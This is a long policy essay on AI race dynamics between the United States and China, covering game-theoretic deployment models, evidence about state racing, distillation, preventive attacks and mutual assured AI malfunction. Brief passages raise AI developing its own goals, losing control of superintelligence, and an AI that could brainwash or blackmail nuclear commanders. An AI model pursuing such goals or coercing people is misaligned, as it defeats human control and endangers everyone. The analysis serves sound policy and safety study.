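Suppose deployment costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost 10. The rivals deploy once the prize exceeds 2, though deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 12. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". At a prize of 6, for example, deploying has an expected payoff of −3 and waiting has one of −5, so each side prefers to deploy. If the catastrophe would cost 100, the rivals still deploy above 2, but the expected payoff is positive only above 102.

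Even the higher threshold is too low for the two countries' combined interests, because each counts only its own losses. A planner who cared about both would deploy only above 22 in the first case and 202 in the second.

#### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let p now stand for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can fire. A country that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth zero. The threshold for attacking is then

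(I + (1 − p)·D)/p

With the same numbers, the prize needed to justify war is 12 when the loss from retaliation would be 10, and 102 when the loss would be 100. This is how deterrence should work, with a more destructive war requiring a bigger prize. In Tan's AI race, waiting does not provide this safety.

#### Believing oneself the safer developer

The threshold falls further if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. It then wants to deploy partly to stop the rival from deploying something worse. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". If a country puts its own chance of safety at p and its rival's at r, it deploys when

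V > (I − (p − r)·D)/p

Suppose that a country gives itself a 50 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe if it deploys an AI, and gives its rival 45 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, the minimum value the AI must have for the country to deploy it falls from 2 to 1. With a loss of 20, the minimum falls to zero. With a loss of 100 it is negative, so the country would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it, just to be first. The people who most fear a catastrophe could therefore be the most eager to deploy quickly.

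Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified building powerful AI partly by the need to keep others from shaping it. If two rivals each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong, but the belief makes both more willing to race.

Conversely, a country that put the chance of safety at 55 percent for its rival and 50 percent for itself would wait unless the prize exceeded 3, assuming a catastrophe meant a loss of 10. If the loss were 100, the prize would have to exceed 12.

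### What if the rival might wait?

Tan's algebra is correct, but the catastrophe cancels only because he assumes that waiting means the rival deploys with equal risk. Suppose instead that if one side waits, there is a probability w that the other waits too and nothing happens. Waiting then costs only (1 − w)(1 − p)·D on average, and the threshold for deploying becomes

(I + w·(1 − p)·D)/p

With a deployment cost of 1 and a 50 percent chance of safety, this gives:

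| Chance that the rival also waits | Threshold if catastrophe costs 10 | Threshold if catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 100% | 12 | 102 |

Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait makes the larger catastrophe a serious deterrent. If waiting also gave both sides time to build something safe and share the benefits, the thresholds would be even higher.

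The bottom row has the same thresholds as Tan's nuclear case, because in that case he assumes that a country that doesn't attack will be left alone. Much of his contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore comes from his assumptions about the rival. A government that was certain enemy missiles were about to launch would also expect terrible damage whether or not it fired. In the LessWrong post's version, a country that expects an attack loses 4 by striking first and 5 by waiting, because a first strike destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it.

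Tan still has some reason to treat the cases differently. Nuclear powers can expect each other to wait because each could retaliate after an attack. A country that loses a race to superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, so its rival has less to fear from going first. The remaining deterrent is the rival's fear of losing control of the superintelligence.

The cancellation also fails if the rival would wait before deploying. Suppose the delay let the rival raise its chance of safety from 50 to 60 percent. The threshold would then be 4 if the harm from a catastrophe were 10 and 22 if it were 100. Tan's result is therefore most plausible at the very end of a close race, when each side believes the other could deploy within days. He accepts that a leader that knew its rival was far from deployment could weigh harms and benefits normally again.

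Tan says he differs from Abraham and colleagues because they study countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while in his own model the rival accelerates by default. That is right, so the two models hardly disagree. In the RAND game and the LessWrong model, too, the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect a country's choice when its rival is certain to accelerate. All three models imply that fear of a catastrophe can restrain a country that has some hope its rival will wait, but won't restrain one that is sure its rival will go ahead at the same risk.

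Tan's model and the RAND game have different implications for a smaller AI disaster that frightened governments. In Tan's model, such a warning changes nothing if it only persuades both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. If each side also thinks itself the safer developer, the warning speeds up the race. In the RAND game, the same warning could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where restraint is stable. It would probably help most if it came before either side believed the other was about to finish.

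### Can a cautious country still win?

Tan also assumes that a side that waits gets only the consequences of its rival's decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that "pauses" can still win, but it takes every precaution, which makes it slower and completely safe.

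Let C measure how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Suppose the countries are equally capable, losing safely is worth nothing, and the outcome depends closely on speed. The paper's formulas then give three ranges for C. If C is below about 1.6, both countries race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. If C is above 8.9, each country does better to pause even if its rival races. The country that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of winning. Because its win would be completely safe, pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

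These thresholds fall if the loser shares in the benefits or if the outcome is harder to predict. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty, the thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If neither side can be confident that speed will bring victory, both have less reason to take risks to go faster.

An unequal race can have a different result. Suppose one country would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has the most to gain from being careful, while the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing.

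Roussel and colleagues present this as an argument for a moratorium on superintelligence, but it doesn't quite support one. When both countries pause in their model, one of them still builds superintelligence, though safely, so pausing is more like slow and careful development than a ban. If a country that paused had no chance of winning against a racer, the catastrophe would again cancel out of the comparison, and a country whose rival raced would always do better by racing too. Their best argument for unilateral restraint therefore applies only to a country that slows down, not to one that stops.

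### Prizes, beliefs and the effect of one's own choice

The assumption that the winner takes everything also does a lot of work in these models. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, Tan's threshold for deploying becomes

I/((1 − 2S)·p)

With the earlier numbers, it rises from 2 to 4 if the loser gets a quarter of the prize, and to 10 if the loser gets 40 percent. If the two sides share equally, neither has a reason to rush. Abraham and colleagues note that the second country might even do better than the first by learning from the first country's mistakes. However, Tan's equations assume that the loser of a winner-take-all race gets nothing, when it might also lose its independence. Counting that loss would make deploying first more attractive than it is in his calculations.

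Restraint also requires both countries to take the danger seriously. Suppose g = 2 in the RAND game, and one government puts the expected harm at 1 while the other puts it at 10. The first will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the second knows this, it has no reason to hold back either. One sufficiently optimistic country can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. There is little historical evidence of how governments would judge such a risk. Scientists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they found it extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between giving up the bomb and accepting a serious chance of killing everyone.

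Giving rivals more options can also make the outcome worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round game. In the model, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose to sabotage each other.

Finally, these games mostly assume that a country has to guess its rival's choice. Real races take years, and each side can see at least some of what the other is doing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

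The RAND payoffs show how much this could matter. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, accelerating looked better whatever the rival did. Suppose the rival will certainly accelerate if it sees the other country accelerating, but might respond to caution with caution. Accelerating then gives a payoff of 5. Caution gives 6 if the rival follows and 3 if it doesn't, so caution is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow. With c = 4, the threshold falls to one-third. A government that announces it is in a race to win makes both thresholds harder to reach, because its rivals will use the announcement to predict its behavior.

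## Whether the United States and China are racing

Many American politicians and executives say that the United States and China are already racing to build the most powerful AI. If so, neither country can expect the other to hold back, and in the game models both have little reason for caution. Even if the two countries are not racing, claims that they are could help to start a race.

### What would count as an arms race

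"Race" can mean several kinds of competition. In an arms race towards superintelligence, governments try to build it before their rivals because they expect the winner to dominate. In commercial rivalry, companies compete for customers and investors, often within one country. Armies and industries can also compete to make better use of AI that everybody has. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, called this an "adoption competition" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

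All of these lead to bigger data centres and talk of winning. Other evidence separates them better:

| Evidence | Suggests an arms race towards superintelligence | Suggests commerce or adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Leaders want AGI or superintelligence, and want it first | Leaders want growth, productivity and market share |
| State money | One large state project to build it | Subsidies for chips, robots and AI in many industries |
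| Military control | Armed forces direct the leading projects | Armed forces buy or adapt commercial AI |
| Secrecy | Governments classify the research | Companies keep trade secrets but sell or publish their models |
| Reactions | Each government speeds up when the other advances | Companies respond to competitors in any country |

Any one of these can mislead. Governments may hide their aims, and in a crisis a state could take over a commercial project quickly.

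### The American record

In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. This was an open call for an arms race in the strict sense, but the commission can only advise, and the government has not set up such a project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a programme called the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to apply AI to scientific research. Private companies still own the leading American models and decide what to build next.

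The Biden administration's aims were closer to an arms race than its public statements suggested. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several senior administration officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and keeping China from reaching AGI first later became a main purpose of such controls.

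Under Trump, the rhetoric about a race became more forceful, but the goal became less clear. He has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. But *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the plan defines winning as having the largest "AI ecosystem", which would let the United States set standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI official, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

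If the United States is competing for market share, selling chips to China makes sense, and the administration has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one. Rendall and colleagues also see these sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. However, the United States has tightened other restrictions by sanctioning more Chinese companies and starting an initiative to keep chip and mineral supply chains among trusted partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*.

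The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is about 31 percent a year, faster than the growth rate in Wallace's definition of an arms race, but his definition applies to whole military budgets. The $1.8 billion was about 0.2 percent of the $842 billion that the Pentagon requested for 2024. Scharre cited a broader count by Bloomberg, which put AI at about 1 percent of the defence budget. He called that "not even a priority" and said the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

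Those figures predate the present policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Hegseth has also written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. The policy trades safety for speed, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. However, it applies to putting AI into military systems, and Hegseth has not taken charge of the companies that might build superintelligence.

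### The Chinese record

Chinese leaders have wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set 2030 as the target date. Their stated reasons are mostly economic, and China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through every industry, which officials hope will raise growth and make up for an ageing workforce. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for AGI.

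Specialists in Chinese policy interpret the record the same way. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Congress in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. His *China is running multiple AI races*, also from Brookings, describes Chinese developers as competing to make AI more efficient, more widely used and better integrated with physical machines.

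Funds guided by the Chinese state put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Greek site Enikos. That averages less than $8 billion a year, whereas private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025. That year, the Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more, so the funding gap may be closing.

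How China uses its computing power is better evidence of whether it is racing than how much it has. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that in January 2026 President Xi Jinping called for a "whole-of-nation" effort on AI but warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Earlier spending had left data centres with unused computing power, and the authorities have begun to sell the surplus. A government rushing to build AGI would more likely have concentrated its best chips on that project. Transformer finds no sign that China is doing this, although any serious state-led attempt would require it.

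The openness of Chinese AI companies is also evidence against an arms race. The leading ones publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of many of their best models. A government that hoped to be the first to have a weapon wouldn't usually let companies give it away.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that the two countries are racing. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal report from September, quotes a top Chinese official who called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and described it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. A foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws by itself, the Chinese government reacted with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August, one of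 those companies, Z.AI, said it had matched Mythos.

The response to Mythos is the clearest case of the action and reaction that McNamara described, but its goal was narrower than superintelligence. Any government would want to find the vulnerabilities in its own software before a foreign government did.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. Z.AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would work for two years on AI systems that improve themselves and would spend billions of dollars on safety. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

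The Chinese Communist Party may be starting to consider the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In mid-November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing AI development. This is hard to interpret, because leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have reason both to fear it and to want to control the first one.

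The public record shows that China's government is determined to catch up in AI and that Chinese companies want AGI, but it does not show a state project to reach superintelligence first.

### How far behind China is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, which would matter most if AI were speeding up research inside the labs.

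The gap in computing power looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

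If Chinese developers had only 7 percent of American research compute overall, Jones's equation with λ = 0.6 implies that they would advance at about a fifth of the American pace from the same starting point. A comparison of two data centres can't establish the national ratio, but a lag of only three months still needs explaining. Part of the explanation is that it is easier to follow an advance than to make it first. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked, but the release proved that letting models reason at length was worth the effort. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

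Chinese developers may also be learning directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's complaint that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

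Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Sources disagree about how much it has narrowed the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

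If the official is right, much of China's progress depends on access to American products, and faster progress at an American lab also speeds up its Chinese rivals. China would then have trouble overtaking the United States through distillation, and would fall further behind if American companies stopped selling their best models. If distillation matters less, Chinese labs could keep up even without that access, and might sometimes lead.

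Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the contest. Scharre thinks even six to twelve months makes no difference to the military balance today, because the American armed forces are at least five years behind the frontier in using AI. In an intelligence explosion, the same lag could be decisive, as in the earlier example where a six-month lead grew into a 32-fold advantage in research labour.

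### Three risks of starting a race

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they found that only Washington was promoting the story of a race. They note that this describes China's public behaviour. The analyses of China that they cite date mostly from 2025 and early 2026, before the reaction to Mythos became known, so their conclusion is less secure than it would have been a year ago.

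They name three risks of provoking a race. The first is that the United States might lose. This is the weakest argument for restraint, because a country that holds back can also lose. The risk is a reason for restraint only if China would not have entered the race unprovoked.

The second risk is war. Faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might tempt some countries to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Governments cannot compare algorithms as easily as they can count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might expect to win a war or fear that they were about to fall behind.

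The third is losing control of AI far more intelligent than people. A race would leave less time for research on alignment and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. It would also add to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several developers judge separately whether a system is safe, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent. This risk is the strongest of the three because it does not depend on which country is ahead.

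### The dispute over the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further than Rendall and colleagues, calling the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction" created almost entirely by Americans. In 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

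These companies have found the story useful. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, which repeats the account, adds that one official later concluded Altman's claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy.

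A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The sceptical sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him too. The evidence from Kyle Chan and Scharre therefore matters more, because each reached a similar view in a different way.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, first raised a separate objection in TIME in 2023. In an arms race, each side gains by going faster whatever the other does, but this may not be true of AI, because the first to build an uncontrollable system would suffer from it too. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares countries to cities that are each dragging a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so other cities' haste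 is a poor reason to pull in the biggest one.

Grace's argument does not depend on what China intends, because both countries could be going as fast as they can and still be mistaken about their interests. The game models differed on the same question, and the answer depended on how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would prevent it.

### The case for treating the race as real

People who believe the two countries are racing can accept most of the evidence about Chinese policy. Nations can compete for power through AI without making AGI their official goal, which is how Kyle Chan describes the contest in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Governments can also change their goals much faster than they can build data centres. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI. The order to match Mythos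 and the article in *Qiushi* are roughly what the early stages of that change would look like. If China did change course, a three-month lead would give the United States little time to respond.

Some also argue that safety requires a lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. He wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world.

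Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumed too much. China might start a war before the United States built superintelligence, and an American monopoly on it could help a dictator at home. The plan also needs a government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. Arbel and Tokson add that the contest has no end point. They think the only lasting way to win would be to conquer China or destroy its ability to do AI research, and that people who talk about winning should say whether they mean that.

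Arbel and Tokson doubt that even self-improving AI would give a durable advantage, because competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Their argument is incomplete, because the leader might act while its advantage was still growing.

The argument for having a lead supports chip controls more than it supports developing AI faster. Controls can widen a lead by slowing the rival, without cutting short anyone's safety work. But American restrictions have also pushed China to invest more in its own chips, much as the loss of Soviet help in the 1960s led it to develop nuclear weapons alone.

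Sarah Kreps makes an unusual case for racing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which no government knows how close its rivals are, and that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. But racing countries have strong reasons to hide their progress, so the race might become faster without becoming more open.

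### Would companies race without China?

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The companies would probably keep racing even if the superpowers stopped. An American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab, and the leading companies swap places in the rankings almost every month. In the same volume as Kreps, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that this competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

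Their leaders seem to recognise the problem. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed, as did Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind. Agreeing requires no sacrifice, though, until a company actually slows down. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, made worse by the pressure of selling shares to the public.

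Competition between companies could therefore produce most of the pressure to hurry, but one government could relieve much of it. A law that slowed every American developer equally would remove their fear of losing ground to one another. China matters most when the United States considers such a law, because it would not bind Moonshot or Z.AI. Opponents of California's 2024 bill to require safety tests, for example, warned that it would let China take the lead. Chinese models are three months behind, so a three-month pause could end the United States' public lead if Chinese progress continued at the same pace. But if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down too.

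## Deterrence and stability during a race

China could stay a few months behind the United States for years without giving either government a reason to attack. But a country that expects the gap to widen until its rival can dominate it might use force while it still can, even if the two have no other serious quarrel. Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

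War harms everyone, so both sides would usually do better with a deal. But the rising country would have to promise not to exploit its future strength, and once it is strong, nobody can hold it to the promise. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States might reassure China before building superintelligence. The United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would not want to accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI followed the rule.

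### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing aircraft that are about to take off on a raid, responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent. A preventive attack, such as bombing an unfinished reactor, responds to a threat that may be months or years away. An attack on a project to build superintelligence would nearly always be preventive, because nobody could use the system yet, although writers on AI often call both kinds of attack "pre-emptive".

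Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet government about it. They didn't go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as preventive action, as well as bombing.

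A simple calculation gives the point at which attacking beats waiting. Let H be the harm a country expects if its rival comes to dominate it, and d the probability of that happening if nobody interferes. Let s be the chance that an attack would stop the rival's project, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking is better when

s·d·H > K

If H is 100, the country should attack once the probability of domination exceeds these values:

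| Cost of the attack | 25% chance of success | 50% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (deniable sabotage) | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 30 (open attack) | never | 60% | 33% |
| 60 (serious risk of nuclear war) | never | never | 67% |

Attacking makes sense for someone who risks very little by it, even when the attack will probably fail and the threat is remote. Mueller therefore warns that better defences may not deter such an attacker.

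A country can usually wait and learn more before it attacks, an option the table leaves out. Suppose that an open attack costs 30 and has a 90 percent chance of success, and that the probability of domination is 50 percent. Attacking now brings an average gain of 15. Waiting until the country knows whether the threat is real brings an average gain of 30, because half the time it avoids an unnecessary attack. But if the rival is moving its computers into bunkers, and the chance of success will fall to 50 percent in the meantime, waiting brings only 10. Attacking at once is then the better option, even though the country doesn't yet know whether the threat is real.

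Pre-emption is much easier to justify. If war is about to start anyway, its harm cancels out of the comparison, as the catastrophe does in Tan's model, so any advantage from going first is enough.

### Could superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

For a nuclear power, H is enormous only if AI could take away its ability to retaliate. James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that even huge economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. His example is North Korea, which has about half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less, and conflicts now to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

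Superintelligence would change this only if it could disarm a rival before launch or stop the rival's weapons on the way.

Submarines and mobile launchers survive because enemies cannot find them. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, advanced AI might locate submarines from their wakes or from tiny temperature changes in the water. An attacker would still have to destroy nearly everything at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If each has a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed, that chance is still about 10 percent.

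Fearon doubts that an attacker could even know these probabilities. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force, and a simulation would depend on untestable assumptions. The defender can also add decoys, move its launchers at random, or keep submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy submarines. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be intractable for any computer. AI could also help the defender hide, for example by guiding underwater drones that imitate submarines.

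An attack on the command system is a different problem, because one flaw might disable many weapons at once. The American system has more than 250 parts on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Fearon proposes cutting such systems off from outside networks more rigorously and using codes printed on paper. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its commanders recovered. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail those commanders, though he suspects that such an AI would create bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

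Perfect missile defence looks even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and even the Golden Dome design whose cost the CBO estimated could stop only ten missiles at once. A country whose missiles could not get through would look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

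Fearon makes a good case that a disarming attack would be a terrible gamble. But in his argument the defender usually has time to respond, and an intelligence explosion might let an attacker invent new sensors faster than a rival could build new submarines. The attacker would also need time to manufacture and install the sensors.

### The fear of being disarmed

Fear of a disarming attack can cause a war even if such an attack is impossible. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a country might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects the other of preparing to fire.

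A frightened government may also make its weapons easier to launch. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system that can delegate the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want the United States to have a similar system that uses AI. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they also make a false alarm more likely to kill millions of people.

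Uncertainty could restrain an attacker too, since a general who cannot tell decoys from launchers has less reason to attack. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* extends this idea to the outcome of the race. While the outcome is unclear, nobody has to expect defeat. If the winner became obvious, the expected loser might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. A country that publicly announces it is about to win could therefore endanger itself.

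### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to take the opposite view to Fearon's, which would give them a reason to attack a rival's data centres. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival building superintelligence might keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either would threaten a country's survival, so the country would disable the rival's project before it was finished. If every government expects its project to be disabled, none has much reason to start one.

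They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. The threats form an escalation ladder. A country would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the other side has a chance to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM describes the default, because powerful countries already have the motive and the means to sabotage one another's projects. They also argue that governments should make it more stable, for example by saying which projects they would attack, accepting inspections, and not fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Critics found it hard to tell which of these claims the paper was making, and one of its defenders conceded in the comments on Wildeford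 and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this could have been clearer.

MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, despite its name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country acts before its rival has the weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and calls this pre-emption, but by the definitions above it is prevention.

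In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis agrees that countries will not remain passive while a rival builds superintelligence. But he checked the proposal against a list of conditions for successful deterrence and concluded that it would be neither effective nor stable. Most of the dispute concerns four requirements.

#### Seeing a rival's progress

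In 1949 the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from weather aircraft that collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with this evidence, some senior officials didn't want to believe it. The Modern War Institute doesn't expect such an unmistakable signal when someone builds superintelligence.

Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. Abecassis adds that developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and often find ways to make a model more capable after its main training. METR's experience at Anthropic supports him. Even months of access to staff and internal data left METR with a wide range of estimates, and foreign spies would usually have less information.

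Poor information leads to attacks on the wrong targets. Suppose that 5 percent of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 32 percent of its warnings are then correct. In the earlier table, if every dangerous project would lead to domination, a 32 percent chance that the target is dangerous is just short of justifying an open attack that would very probably succeed, but it easily justifies deniable sabotage. A government that reasoned this way would therefore mostly sabotage harmless projects.

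Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic. They say that security at most AI companies is lax, that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that most projections give months or years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give countries enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a country would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would look like blackmail.

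*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's AI development and is able to sabotage it. Governments could increase both capabilities, and the most dangerous time would be before they did so.

#### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. If the next stage took only weeks, a rival would have to detect the project, decide what to do and stop it in that time.

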